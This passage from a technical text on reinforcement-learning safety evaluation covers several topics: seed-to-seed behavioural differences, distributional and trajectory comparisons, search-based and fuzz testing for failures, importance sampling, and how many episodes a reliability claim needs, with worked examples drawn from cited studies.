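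Retraining reduced failures in all five tasks, but the rewards in those tasks already favoured staying upright or reaching the goal. He et al. take the reward as given and say that designing it is a separate problem. A tester can keep the paper's paired runs and apply a safety rule to both trajectories to see whether the policy with the higher return was also safer.

He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger can't do better than the original policy, the original is close to the best possible. This argument is weaker, because a poor challenger would also fail to do better. In the valley task, for example, one training method produced challengers with a higher average return than another method did, but it flagged only 2,144 cases, compared with 3,752 for the other method.

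### Retraining with a new seed

Retraining can produce a policy that behaves differently, even without any deliberate change. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks, repeating the training with ten random seeds. The seed affects, for example, the network's initial weights and the experience it learns from. With standard algorithms, the policies generally earned high returns but acted very differently from one another. In a task that rewards a two-legged "cheetah" for running, one policy began with a small hop, another by walking, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

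To measure such differences, Hussing and colleagues compare the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same state. They use a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose basic form is:

D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σ π₁(a | s) log [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)]

The sum is over all actions, or an integral if actions are continuous, and the divergence is zero only if the probabilities are identical. Suppose one lander policy fires the main engine with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, while another does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Swapping the policies gives about 0.51, so Hussing and colleagues use a symmetric version. They average it over the states the trained policies visit and over pairs of training runs.

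They also developed QED, a change to the training algorithm that makes separate runs more alike. It trains two estimates of future reward side by side and makes the policy's choices more random wherever the estimates disagree. This makes early chance differences less likely to lead separate runs to different ways of moving.

QED reduced the divergence about a hundredfold with little loss of return. Some of this reduction could come from the policies acting more randomly, because two policies that both act almost at random choose each action with similar probability. But the actions also became more alike, and the three cheetah policies trained with QED all began with the same wide jump. Pushing the divergence as low as possible reduced the return by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with another.

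Hussing and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between runs made any policy less safe, and they note that many tasks have several valid strategies. Ten policies that behave alike could also all be dangerous in the same way. Still, their results mean that a safety test applies only to the network tested, and a retrained network needs its own test even if its return is the same. McNemar's test likewise compares two particular networks. To show that one training algorithm is safer than another, an engineer has to train several policies with each.

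### Comparing distributions of cost

To compare danger without choosing a single limit, a tester can use first-order stochastic dominance. Let C be a cost that measures danger in one episode, such as peak exceedance. A new policy is at least as safe as an old one in this sense if, for every level c:

Pr(C_new > c) ≤ Pr(C_old > c)

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) gives the definition for quantities where higher is better, along with a related theorem from 1969. Applied to costs, the theorem implies that the condition holds exactly when the new policy's expected penalty is equal to or lower than the old policy's under every penalty that never falls as the cost rises. When it holds, a passenger, a manufacturer and a regulator would all accept the new policy as at least as safe, even if they disagree about how much worse a severe violation is than a mild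 one.

Often neither policy dominates. An earlier example compared a policy that exceeds a limit by 1 unit in 10% of runs with one that exceeds it by 10 units in 1% of runs. The first is more likely to exceed the limit by more than 0.5 units, and the second is more likely to exceed it by more than 5. The choice between them depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the excess.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, measure how far one distribution falls short of dominating another. They use the measure to train language models to give fewer harmful answers, but it works for any cost. If q(u) is the u quantile of a policy's cost, the amount by which the new policy falls short is

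∫₀¹ max(0, q_new(u) − q_old(u)) du

In the example, the policy with frequent mild violations has quantiles 1 unit higher over 9% of the range, which gives 0.09. The policy with rare severe violations has quantiles 9 units higher over 1% of the range, which also gives 0.09. Each policy therefore falls short of the other by the same amount. The sum of the two shortfalls, 0.18, is the Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. Wu and colleagues point out that such a distance can help to match two distributions but doesn't show which is better.

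Dominance also doesn't show which starting conditions lead to high costs. If two policies have identical cost distributions but fail from different starting conditions, they count as equally safe. A tester needs the paired results to see the difference.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, compare the full set of trajectories that each policy produces. They point out that networks with different weights may behave in the same way, so comparing the weights would be misleading. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is the largest gap in average value that any function from a permitted set can find between the two sets of trajectories. With a suitable set of functions, its square has a simple formula:

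MMD² = E[k(τ, τ′)] − 2E[k(τ, σ)] + E[k(σ, σ′)]

Here τ and τ′ are two independent trajectories from the first policy, σ and σ′ are two from the second, and k measures the similarity between two trajectories. The result is zero if the policies produce the same distribution of trajectories, and it grows as trajectories from different policies become less similar relative to trajectories from the same policy.

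To calculate k, Masood and Doshi-Velez turn each trajectory into a list of numbers by joining its states and actions, or by using only one of the two. If two trajectories have different lengths, they compare only as many steps as the shorter one has. The comparison could therefore miss a failure, such as one policy crashing at step 300 after the other has landed at step 200.

One study uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions, to find several good policies that work in different ways. For example, a doctor may want to choose between several small doses and a single large one. Using hospital records of patients with low blood pressure, the study found four distinct treatment policies, each with an estimated quality slightly higher than that of the doctors' own decisions. If one of the two policies being compared is an expert's, MMD can also measure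 how closely the other follows it, which a later section examines.

The size of the distance is a poor guide to safety. Suppose three policies fly a drone past a post, each always taking the same path. The first passes on the left and the second on the right, each with 3 cm to spare. The third also goes left, but 5 cm closer than the first, so it hits the post. For simplicity, we describe each flight only by x, the drone's sideways position in metres from the post's centre as it reaches the post, and let k = exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

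| Policy | Position | MMD² from first policy | Hits the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | 0 | No |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.787 | No |
| Third | −0.45 | 0.0025 | Yes |

By this measure, the second policy differs from the first about 300 times as much as the third does, but only because it takes a different route. It is just as safe as the first. The tester finds the difference in safety by checking whether the drone breaks the rule against touching the post.

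## Testing policies in dangerous situations

A well-trained policy rarely gets into danger from an ordinary start, so ordinary test episodes reveal little about how it handles danger. If a lander always brakes early, a thousand landings don't show whether it could recover from braking late.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than training had used. When they compared 50 versions of the policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36.

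A tester can learn more by placing the policy directly in a dangerous state or by searching for starting conditions that lead to failure.

### Finding boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) calls a state bad if every policy is certain to fail from it. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

For example, suppose a lander is falling at 10 m/s, its engine can slow it by 2 m/s every second, and it must stop by the time it reaches the ground. It needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m to stop, so at 15 m it is already in a bad state. If it chooses an action every tenth of a second, it is in a boundary state at 25.5 m. It can stop if it brakes now, but if it waits one more step it will fall to 24.5 m, which is too low to stop in time.

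Tappler and colleagues find such states with depth-first search, a standard method in software testing:

1. From the start, take one action after another, following a single path.
2. If the path reaches an unsafe state, go back one step and try a different action.
3. If every action from a state has led to failure, go back to the state before it.
4. Stop when a path reaches the goal. This path is the reference trace.
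5. Mark every state on the reference trace where the search had tried another action and turned back. These are the boundary states.

In their small example, the search visits states s₀ to s₁₀. One action from s₁ leads only to dead ends, so the search returns to s₁ and takes the other action, which leads to s₆. It later backtracks to s₇ before reaching the goal at s₁₀. The reference trace is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the boundary states are s₁ and s₇.

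If the environment is partly random, the search has to try each action several times. It needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) tries to have a chance c of seeing an outcome with probability p. For example, it needs 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%.

The tester then replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and lets the policy take over. The policy fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, which must be large enough for a wrong action to take effect. Tappler and colleagues used 40 steps and ran each test 10 times. They also started some tests slightly before or after the boundary states, which exposed failures that the basic tests missed.

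### Results from Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tried the method on policies for the video game Super Mario Bros. After 80,000 training episodes, the safest policy, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10% of the basic tests. The least safe policy, which had the largest set of actions, failed about 38%. It had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had met most often in training.

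The relationship between reward and safety changed during training. After 20,000 episodes, the safest policy earned the lowest reward, but after 80,000 the safest policy earned the highest. Across all policies, all test sets and four stages of training, the correlation between mean reward and failure frequency was −0.7. In a straight-line fit, mean reward would therefore account for about half the variation in failure frequency (0.7² = 0.49), so it is informative but can't replace a safety test.

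Ordinary return may be less informative than this correlation suggests. The rewards appear to come from the safety tests themselves. A policy that died in those tests lost 25 points and the chance to earn more, which would produce some correlation on its own.

Tappler and colleagues also tried a reward that gave less credit for progress, so that the penalty for dying would matter more. After 20,000 episodes, the resulting policies were less safe in all but one comparison. This may be because they had learned the game less well.

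### Limits of the boundary tests

The search followed only one route to the goal. A policy that takes another route may face boundary states that the tests don't include. The search also used only two actions, running and jumping to the right. A policy with more actions may be able to escape from a state where the search found no way out, but it also has more ways to enter dangerous states.

Some of the marked states may not be dangerous, because the search also turns back when it reaches a state it has already visited, even if failure wasn't certain. Where outcomes are random, a state can count as a boundary state if there is only some chance of escape, so even a perfect policy may sometimes fail there.

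A policy might also never reach the boundary state by itself, so the 38% is not the chance of failing in an ordinary game. Its failure there still matters if a gust of wind or another driver could put it in that state.

If there are few possible starts, a tester can run the policy from each one. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) did this for Atari games in which only the start was random. It checked policies from five leading training algorithms against 43 safety rules, and every algorithm's policies broke 24 of them. One rule was not to let a gun overheat, which a policy could always obey by not firing.

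### Breeding and mutating test cases

Most tasks have far too many possible starts for this, so testers use what they learn from each run to choose the next. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising episodes:

1. Run the policy from random starts to get a first set of episodes.
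2. Score each episode on three measures: its reward, its predicted chance of containing a failure, and how strongly the policy preferred its chosen actions to the next best ones.
3. Cut one episode at a random point and join it to part of another that passes through a similar state.
4. Make a small random change to some episodes.
5. Keep the best candidates and repeat.

To find failures, Zolfagharian and colleagues favor episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, and weak preferences between the agent's possible actions. Reward alone would be a poor guide because it may not account for every hazard. They predict the chance of failure with a model trained on earlier safe and unsafe episodes.

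The method found significantly more failures than random testing in cart-pole and in driving a car out of a valley. It needs a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions and always makes the same choice in the same state. Joining episodes at states that are similar but not identical can produce a sequence that could never happen, so a tester has to confirm each failure by running the policy.

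Fuzzing is a simpler approach that makes small changes to starting conditions and keeps the promising conditions to change further. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods with random testing. Each had 12 hours to find failures in the same driving policy in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator. The table shows averages over five attempts.

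| Method | Tests run | Failures found | Failures per test | Distinct kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,377 | 157 | 6.61% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.19% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.02% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.92% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.33% | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.81% | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of failure. The starting conditions that led to failures were almost entirely different for each method, which is a good reason to use more than one. In two simpler tasks, random testing found more failures than every method except MDPFuzz, largely because it could run so many tests.

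A search may produce tests that no policy could pass. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, separately trained policy succeeded in the same test. This excludes impossible tests, but it also discards any real weakness the two policies share. They defined failure broadly enough to include cars that took too long to arrive.

Finding fewer failures after retraining doesn't prove that a policy has become safer. Kang and colleagues retrained a two-legged walking robot on failures that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. On 1,000 ordinary random tests, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

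### Trying the hardest starts first

Many of these methods use low reward as a sign that failure is near. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows why this can mislead the search for failures. In cart-pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. In Lunar Lander, some of the easier starts led to safe landings with low rewards, which drew the search away from the real failures.

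The paper's own method, PRT, ignores reward. The tester first decides which starting situations look hardest, such as the strongest initial pushes in Lunar Lander. PRT tries those early, then spreads the remaining tests as evenly as possible over the other situations by choosing values far from those already tested. For example, if a starting value can range from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0.3 and 0.8, PRT next tries a value near 0, because 0 is 0.3 from the nearest test while the midpoint between the two tests is only 0.25 away. When a situation has several starting values, PRT sets them one at a time, comparing the new test only with earlier tests that are similar in the values already set.

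Lin and colleagues tested policies that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests, and counted how many tests each method needed to find the first failure. These are averages over 20 attempts:

| Method | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 |

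In the valley task, low rewards surrounded the failures, so MDPFuzz found them quickly. PRT was slower there because the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues had expected. In a fourth task, with a walking humanoid and 47 starting values, PRT had the lowest average, but its advantage over some of the other methods could have been due to chance.

The Lunar Lander result depends on an unusually wide range of starting conditions. Lin and colleagues allowed pushes of up to 1,500 units in each direction, compared with 1,000 in the standard task. The corners that PRT tests first are therefore outside the standard range, and failures there may never occur in normal operation.

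### Learning where a policy fails

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

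| Task | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes to first failure, predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians for five policies in each task. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of about 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. The method relies on the finished policy failing in similar ways to its earlier versions, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

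Another, simpler method was to repeat the starts that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median case. For one policy it found none, because the policy had learned to handle all those starts but could still fail from others.

The tester can also be a learned policy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated person to walk into the path of a factory robot. The simulated person learned to exploit a gap between the areas that the robot's laser scanners covered. The better version caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but the collisions were about as varied.

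The better version based its reward on only the most dangerous moment of each episode. Summing over the whole episode can give too much weight to long near misses, as with the drone flights in an earlier section.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned searches, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, to commercial self-driving truck software. Both found failures, although random testing had found none. Diffusion-based failure sampling needed more computation, but the failures it found were more varied and more likely to occur in practice.

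### From found failures to a failure probability

In the CARLA comparison, the share of tests that failed ranged from 3.81% to 15.19% for the same policy. The share depends on how each method chooses its tests, so it is not a failure probability. Importance sampling can correct for this if the tester knows how much more often each condition appeared in testing than it would in normal use.

Suppose strong gusts affect 1% of landings, but a tester includes them in half of 1,000 tests. The policy fails in 100 of the gusty tests and none of the calm ones. It has failed in 10% of tests, but gusts were 50 times as common as they should be. Each gusty test should therefore count as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a test, and each calm one as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure probability is

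(100 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98)/1,000 = 0.2%

In general, let P(x) be the probability of a starting condition x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the tests. Let Cᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* derives this by multiplying and dividing by Q, which doesn't change the total:

p = Σ C(x) P(x) = Σ C(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x)

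The second sum averages over the biased tests, weighting each by P(x)/Q(x). The same formula works if x is a whole trajectory. In the chapter's aircraft example, biased testing produced 939 collisions and ordinary testing produced 246, yet both gave the same estimated collision probability.

Biased tests give a more precise estimate of the failure rate than the same number of ordinary tests. In the gust example, 1,000 ordinary tests would produce only about two failures. If calm landings never fail, the tester would need about 55,000 ordinary tests to match the precision of the 1,000 biased ones.

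Uesato and colleagues combined this method with their failure predictor. They drew random starts and ran each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 4% had a 20% chance of being run, and one with a risk of 0.01% had a 1% chance, so a failure from the second counted 20 times as much as one from the first. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time.

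That is a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 3,100-fold for finding a single failure. The reduction is smaller because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop after finding one.

Missing a kind of failure can make the estimate too low. If the policy in the gust example also failed in one calm landing in 1,000, its true failure probability would be about 0.3%. But 500 calm tests have a 61% chance of producing no failures, and the estimate would then be about 0.2%. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar problem in methods that adjust Q as they run. In an example with three separate regions of failure, such methods could easily miss the third.

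*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) partly addresses this problem by drawing some tests from normal operating conditions. If 10% of tests come from normal conditions, Q(x) is at least a tenth of P(x), so no weight can exceed 10. This limits how far one unexpected failure can shift the estimate, but the tests may still miss rare failures.

Weights are harder to control when the tester also changes what happens during a run. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) multiplies the weights from every step of a run. If each step has a weight of only 1.02, a 300-step run has a weight of about 380, and a few such runs can dominate the result.

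The tester also has to know P and Q. If gusts affect 2% of landings, the estimate in the example should be 0.4%. Q is often unknown in fuzzing, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. The tester can use the failures from fuzzing to design a fixed Q and then draw new tests from it. For tests that start at boundary states, the tester would need to know how often the policy reaches each state in normal use.

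## How many test episodes a safety claim needs

A tester who searches for failures may find none, but a policy that fails rarely will often pass a short test by luck. The more episodes the policy completes without failing, the lower the failure probability the test supports.

### After a clean record

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all of n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

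(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Any policy with a higher failure probability would complete n episodes without a failure less than 5% of the time.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 1 in 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 1 in 330,000 |

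A set of 40 drone flights without a failure, like those in an earlier section, is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in 14. Supporting the European aviation limit of one in a million for landing too far along the runway would take about 3 million landings without a failure.

Engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, and mentions an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The calculation above gives 22 runs, so the smaller number must depend on further assumptions about the system.

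A zero-failure test also rejects many good policies. Suppose the limit is one failure per 1,000 episodes, and the tester runs 3,000 episodes and accepts a policy only if it never fails. A policy that fails at half the allowed rate has a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

### After some failures

If the test includes one failure, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With two failures it is about 6.3/n, and with three about 7.8/n. To support a limit of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes with no failures or 4,700 with one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses a more cautious method, also finds that one additional failure greatly increased the number of road tests needed for self-driving cars.

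A tester who expects some failures can plan for them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an approximate confidence interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the measured failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To keep the half-width below d, the tester needs

n = z² × p̂/d²

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the policy probably fails half that often. With d = 0.05%, the formula gives about 7,700 episodes. The approximation is rough because we would expect only about four failures in that many episodes. With four failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.12%, still above the limit.

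Many robot studies use far fewer episodes. *RoboLab* (2026) ran each policy 10 times on each of its simulated robot tasks. At a success rate near 90%, 10 episodes give a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 percentage points, and 100 episodes give about ±6.

These figures assume independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does one factory job after another without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. According to the paper, counting every job as a separate observation would understate the uncertainty. If 100 runs of 10 jobs each have no failures, we can safely conclude that at most about 3% of runs contain a failure. Treating the 1,000 jobs as independent would give a bound of 0.3% per job, which the data may not support. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that trials on real robots can also be linked, for example by a shared operator or set-up.

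### The probability that a policy is reliable enough

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that a policy meets a requirement, which the 3/n bound does not. The calculation needs a prior, which describes how likely each level of reliability seemed before the test. Jiang and Yang use this approach to decide whether to approve the landing policies whose touchdown limits are listed in an earlier section.

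Let r be the policy's true reliability, the probability of a safe landing. Jiang and Yang start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of r from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s safe landings and f failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that record, which is proportional to rˢ(1 − r)ᶠ. The result is a beta distribution:

r | data ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

Its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), and it becomes narrower as the number of episodes grows. The requirement is a reliability of at least 95%, so the number that matters is

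q = Pr(r ≥ 0.95 | data)

With a uniform prior, q equals 1 minus the chance that a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time fails at most f times in s + f + 1 episodes. After 10 safe landings in 10 attempts, for example, q = 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43.

| Safe landings | Measured success rate | q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.43 |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | above 0.9999 |
| 96 of 100 | 96% | 0.57 |
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 0.89 |
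| 99 of 100 | 99% | 0.96 |

Jiang and Yang update q after every episode and apply three rules:

- Approve the policy if q is at least 0.95.
- Reject it if q is at most 0.05.
- Otherwise, run another episode.

They make no decision before episode 30 and stop at episode 100, even if q is still between the two thresholds.

A policy with no failures can be approved after 58 episodes. One failure raises the requirement to 92 episodes and two raise it to 123, so a second failure rules out approval within the 100 allowed. Four failures in the first 30 episodes are enough to reject a policy.

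With a uniform prior, 58 clean episodes are enough, one fewer than the zero-failure calculation requires, because the prior has the same effect as one extra success. A more favourable prior would reduce the number further. If the engineer's confidence in the policy were counted as 19 further successes, 39 clean episodes would be enough for approval. The prior therefore needs its own justification.

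### Twelve landing policies

Jiang and Yang applied the rules to 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. Ten were trained with PPO for 1 million to 10 million steps, and two with SAC, another standard algorithm.

| Checkpoint | Success rate | q | Reported stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
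| PPO-3M | 82.1% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-4M | 78.9% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-6M | 88.6% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Continue |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Continue |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

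PPO improved unevenly. Its success rate fell by about 11 points between 2 million and 4 million steps, and by about 7 points between 7 million and 8 million. Chance may explain part of these drops. If two policies were both about 91% reliable and each was tested on 100 episodes, their success counts would differ by 7 or more about 11% of the time.

For PPO-10M, q is only 0.57, so given the data, there is a 43% chance that its true reliability is below the required 95%. A tester who compared only its measured success rate of 95.7% with the requirement would approve it. If it kept succeeding at that rate, it would need about 2,700 episodes for approval under this method.

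Two details in the results don't fit the stated procedure. The first is that SAC-2M was approved at episode 74. A policy with no failures would have passed at episode 58, and one with a single failure would have a q of only 0.89 at episode 74. SAC-2M succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes, so it should have been approved at episode 58 or 92, depending on when it failed.

The second is the success rates, because no policy can succeed in 41.3% or 95.7% of 100 episodes. The values of q match the rates rounded to whole successes out of 100. For example, PPO-6M and PPO-9M have different success rates but the same q, the value for 89 successes. If the rates come from a larger test, q should be calculated from all of its episodes. With 957 successes in 1,000 episodes, PPO-10M's q would be about 0.83, which is still too low for approval.

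Neither problem changes the main lesson about PPO-10M, but both make the experiment hard to reproduce from the paper.

### Checking after every episode

A tester who checks the result after every episode has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they haven't measured how often their procedure approves unreliable policies, but the rules are simple enough to calculate it. A policy passes if its first 58 episodes are clean, or if it fails once in those 58 and then stays clean until episode 92:

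Pr(approve) = r⁵⁸ + 58(1 − r)r⁹¹

| True reliability | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 94% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 7.8% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% |

A policy just short of 95% reliability would pass almost 8% of the time, compared with 3.7% if it were checked only once, at episode 100. Good policies can also have difficulty passing, since one with 98% reliability has only an even chance of approval within 100 episodes.

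*On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes the same problem in medical trials and gives two remedies, a more sceptical prior or a stricter threshold. If Jiang and Yang required a q of 0.97 for approval, the 7.8% would fall to 3.1%. However, a single failure would then prevent approval within 100 episodes, so SAC-2M would pass only if its failure came after a long failure-free run.

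Some statisticians see less of a problem with checking results continuously. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) simulated tests of whether a change had any effect. With continuous checking, 6% of ineffective changes passed, up from 1.8%. But only 9% of the changes that passed were ineffective, close to the 10% limit the method was designed to meet. A Bayesian probability remains valid however often the tester checks, provided the prior is right.

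That condition is hard to meet here. Under a uniform prior, a reliability of 20% is as likely as one of 94%, but engineers rarely submit a policy that usually crashes. Suppose nine in ten submitted policies are 94% reliable and the rest are 99% reliable. The procedure would approve 4% of the first group and 79% of the second, so nearly a third of its approvals would be wrong.

Other sequential tests have stopping rules that keep the overall error rate below a chosen limit. *Physical AI* describes one that compares two robot policies in 10 to 50 trials and can need up to 32% fewer trials than the alternatives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measures other than success or failure, which would suit a quantity such as smallest clearance. A bound meant for a fixed number of episodes is valid only if the tester chooses that number in advance. Adding episodes after a disappointing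 result until the bound looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

### What the landing experiment shows about reward

Jiang and Yang conclude that reward and safety can diverge. They show this mainly in two graphs and give no table of average returns, so a reader can't easily check whether a checkpoint with a higher return was less safe than one with a lower return.

One graph shows unsafe landings among episodes with fairly high rewards. This is evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee a safe landing in a given episode. It is weaker evidence about averages, because a policy with a higher expected return could still have fewer unsafe landings overall.

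The other graph shows reward and success rate improving quickly during training while q stays low. This would happen even if reward tracked safety perfectly, because the requirement is strict and the test is small. With 100 episodes, q is only 0.01 at 90 successes but 0.96 at 99, so a steady improvement in reliability produces a late, sudden rise in q.

A stronger test would be to list every checkpoint's average return and safe-landing rate, with intervals, and look for pairs where the checkpoint with the higher return clearly has the lower safe-landing rate. PPO-7M and PPO-8M would be a good first pair to check, because success drops between them. The experiments on Lunar Lander speed limits and simulated robots in an earlier section are better evidence for the general claim, because they report both return and safety.

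### More episodes or more training runs

Running more test episodes gives a more precise estimate of one network's failure probability. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, as explained earlier.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested eight methods with ten training seeds each and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated drone had to follow a vertical loop without rising above a 3 m ceiling, although the loop went higher. A constrained version of SAC stayed safe in 58.6% of its 10,000 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1 percentage point either way. But the safety rate varied widely from seed to seed. They also averaged the middle half of the ten rates, which gave 64.3% with an interval from 19% to 100%.

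Yun and colleagues' own method was safe in all 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of ten networks. This supports a failure probability of at most 0.3% per episode for each network. The test says less about the training method, because it sampled only ten training runs. Even if all ten networks are safe, up to 26% of future runs could produce an unsafe one, since at that rate ten runs would still all produce safe networks about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Yun and colleagues also have a mathematical proof that their method is safe, so their case doesn't depend on the test alone.

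Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much each source of chance contributes. The task was to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. One kind of policy had a memory and the other did not. Reveron-Fonseca trained each kind with 30 seeds, tested every policy on 64 maps, and then repeated the test three times, because the policies act partly at random. For S seeds, M maps and R repeats, the variance of the average score is

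Var = V_seed/S + V_seed,map/(S × M) + V_noise/(S × M × R) + V_map/M

V_seed measures real differences between training runs, and V_map measures how much harder some maps are than others. V_seed,map measures how much the difficulty of each map varies between runs, and V_noise measures chance differences when the same policy repeats the same map. More repeats reduce only the V_noise term. The V_map term applies only to claims about maps outside the test.

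Detecting a true difference of 10 points in success rate on this task would take 11 seeds for each kind of policy. A difference of 5 points would take 43 seeds, and running every test three times would reduce that only to 36. Chance in the test episodes mattered more for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a policy had "acquired" the task during training. It accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict, and repeating the tests changed the verdict for 8 of 30 policies.

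Supporting a safety claim about new maps requires testing on more maps. Reveron-Fonseca's 64 maps left an uncertainty of about 7 points either way for the policies without memory, and adding more seeds would not have reduced it. Reducing it to 5 points would take at least 140 maps.

Results from a few seeds can also be similar by chance. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with up to 20 seeds on eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results and the results of the next 17 varied more.

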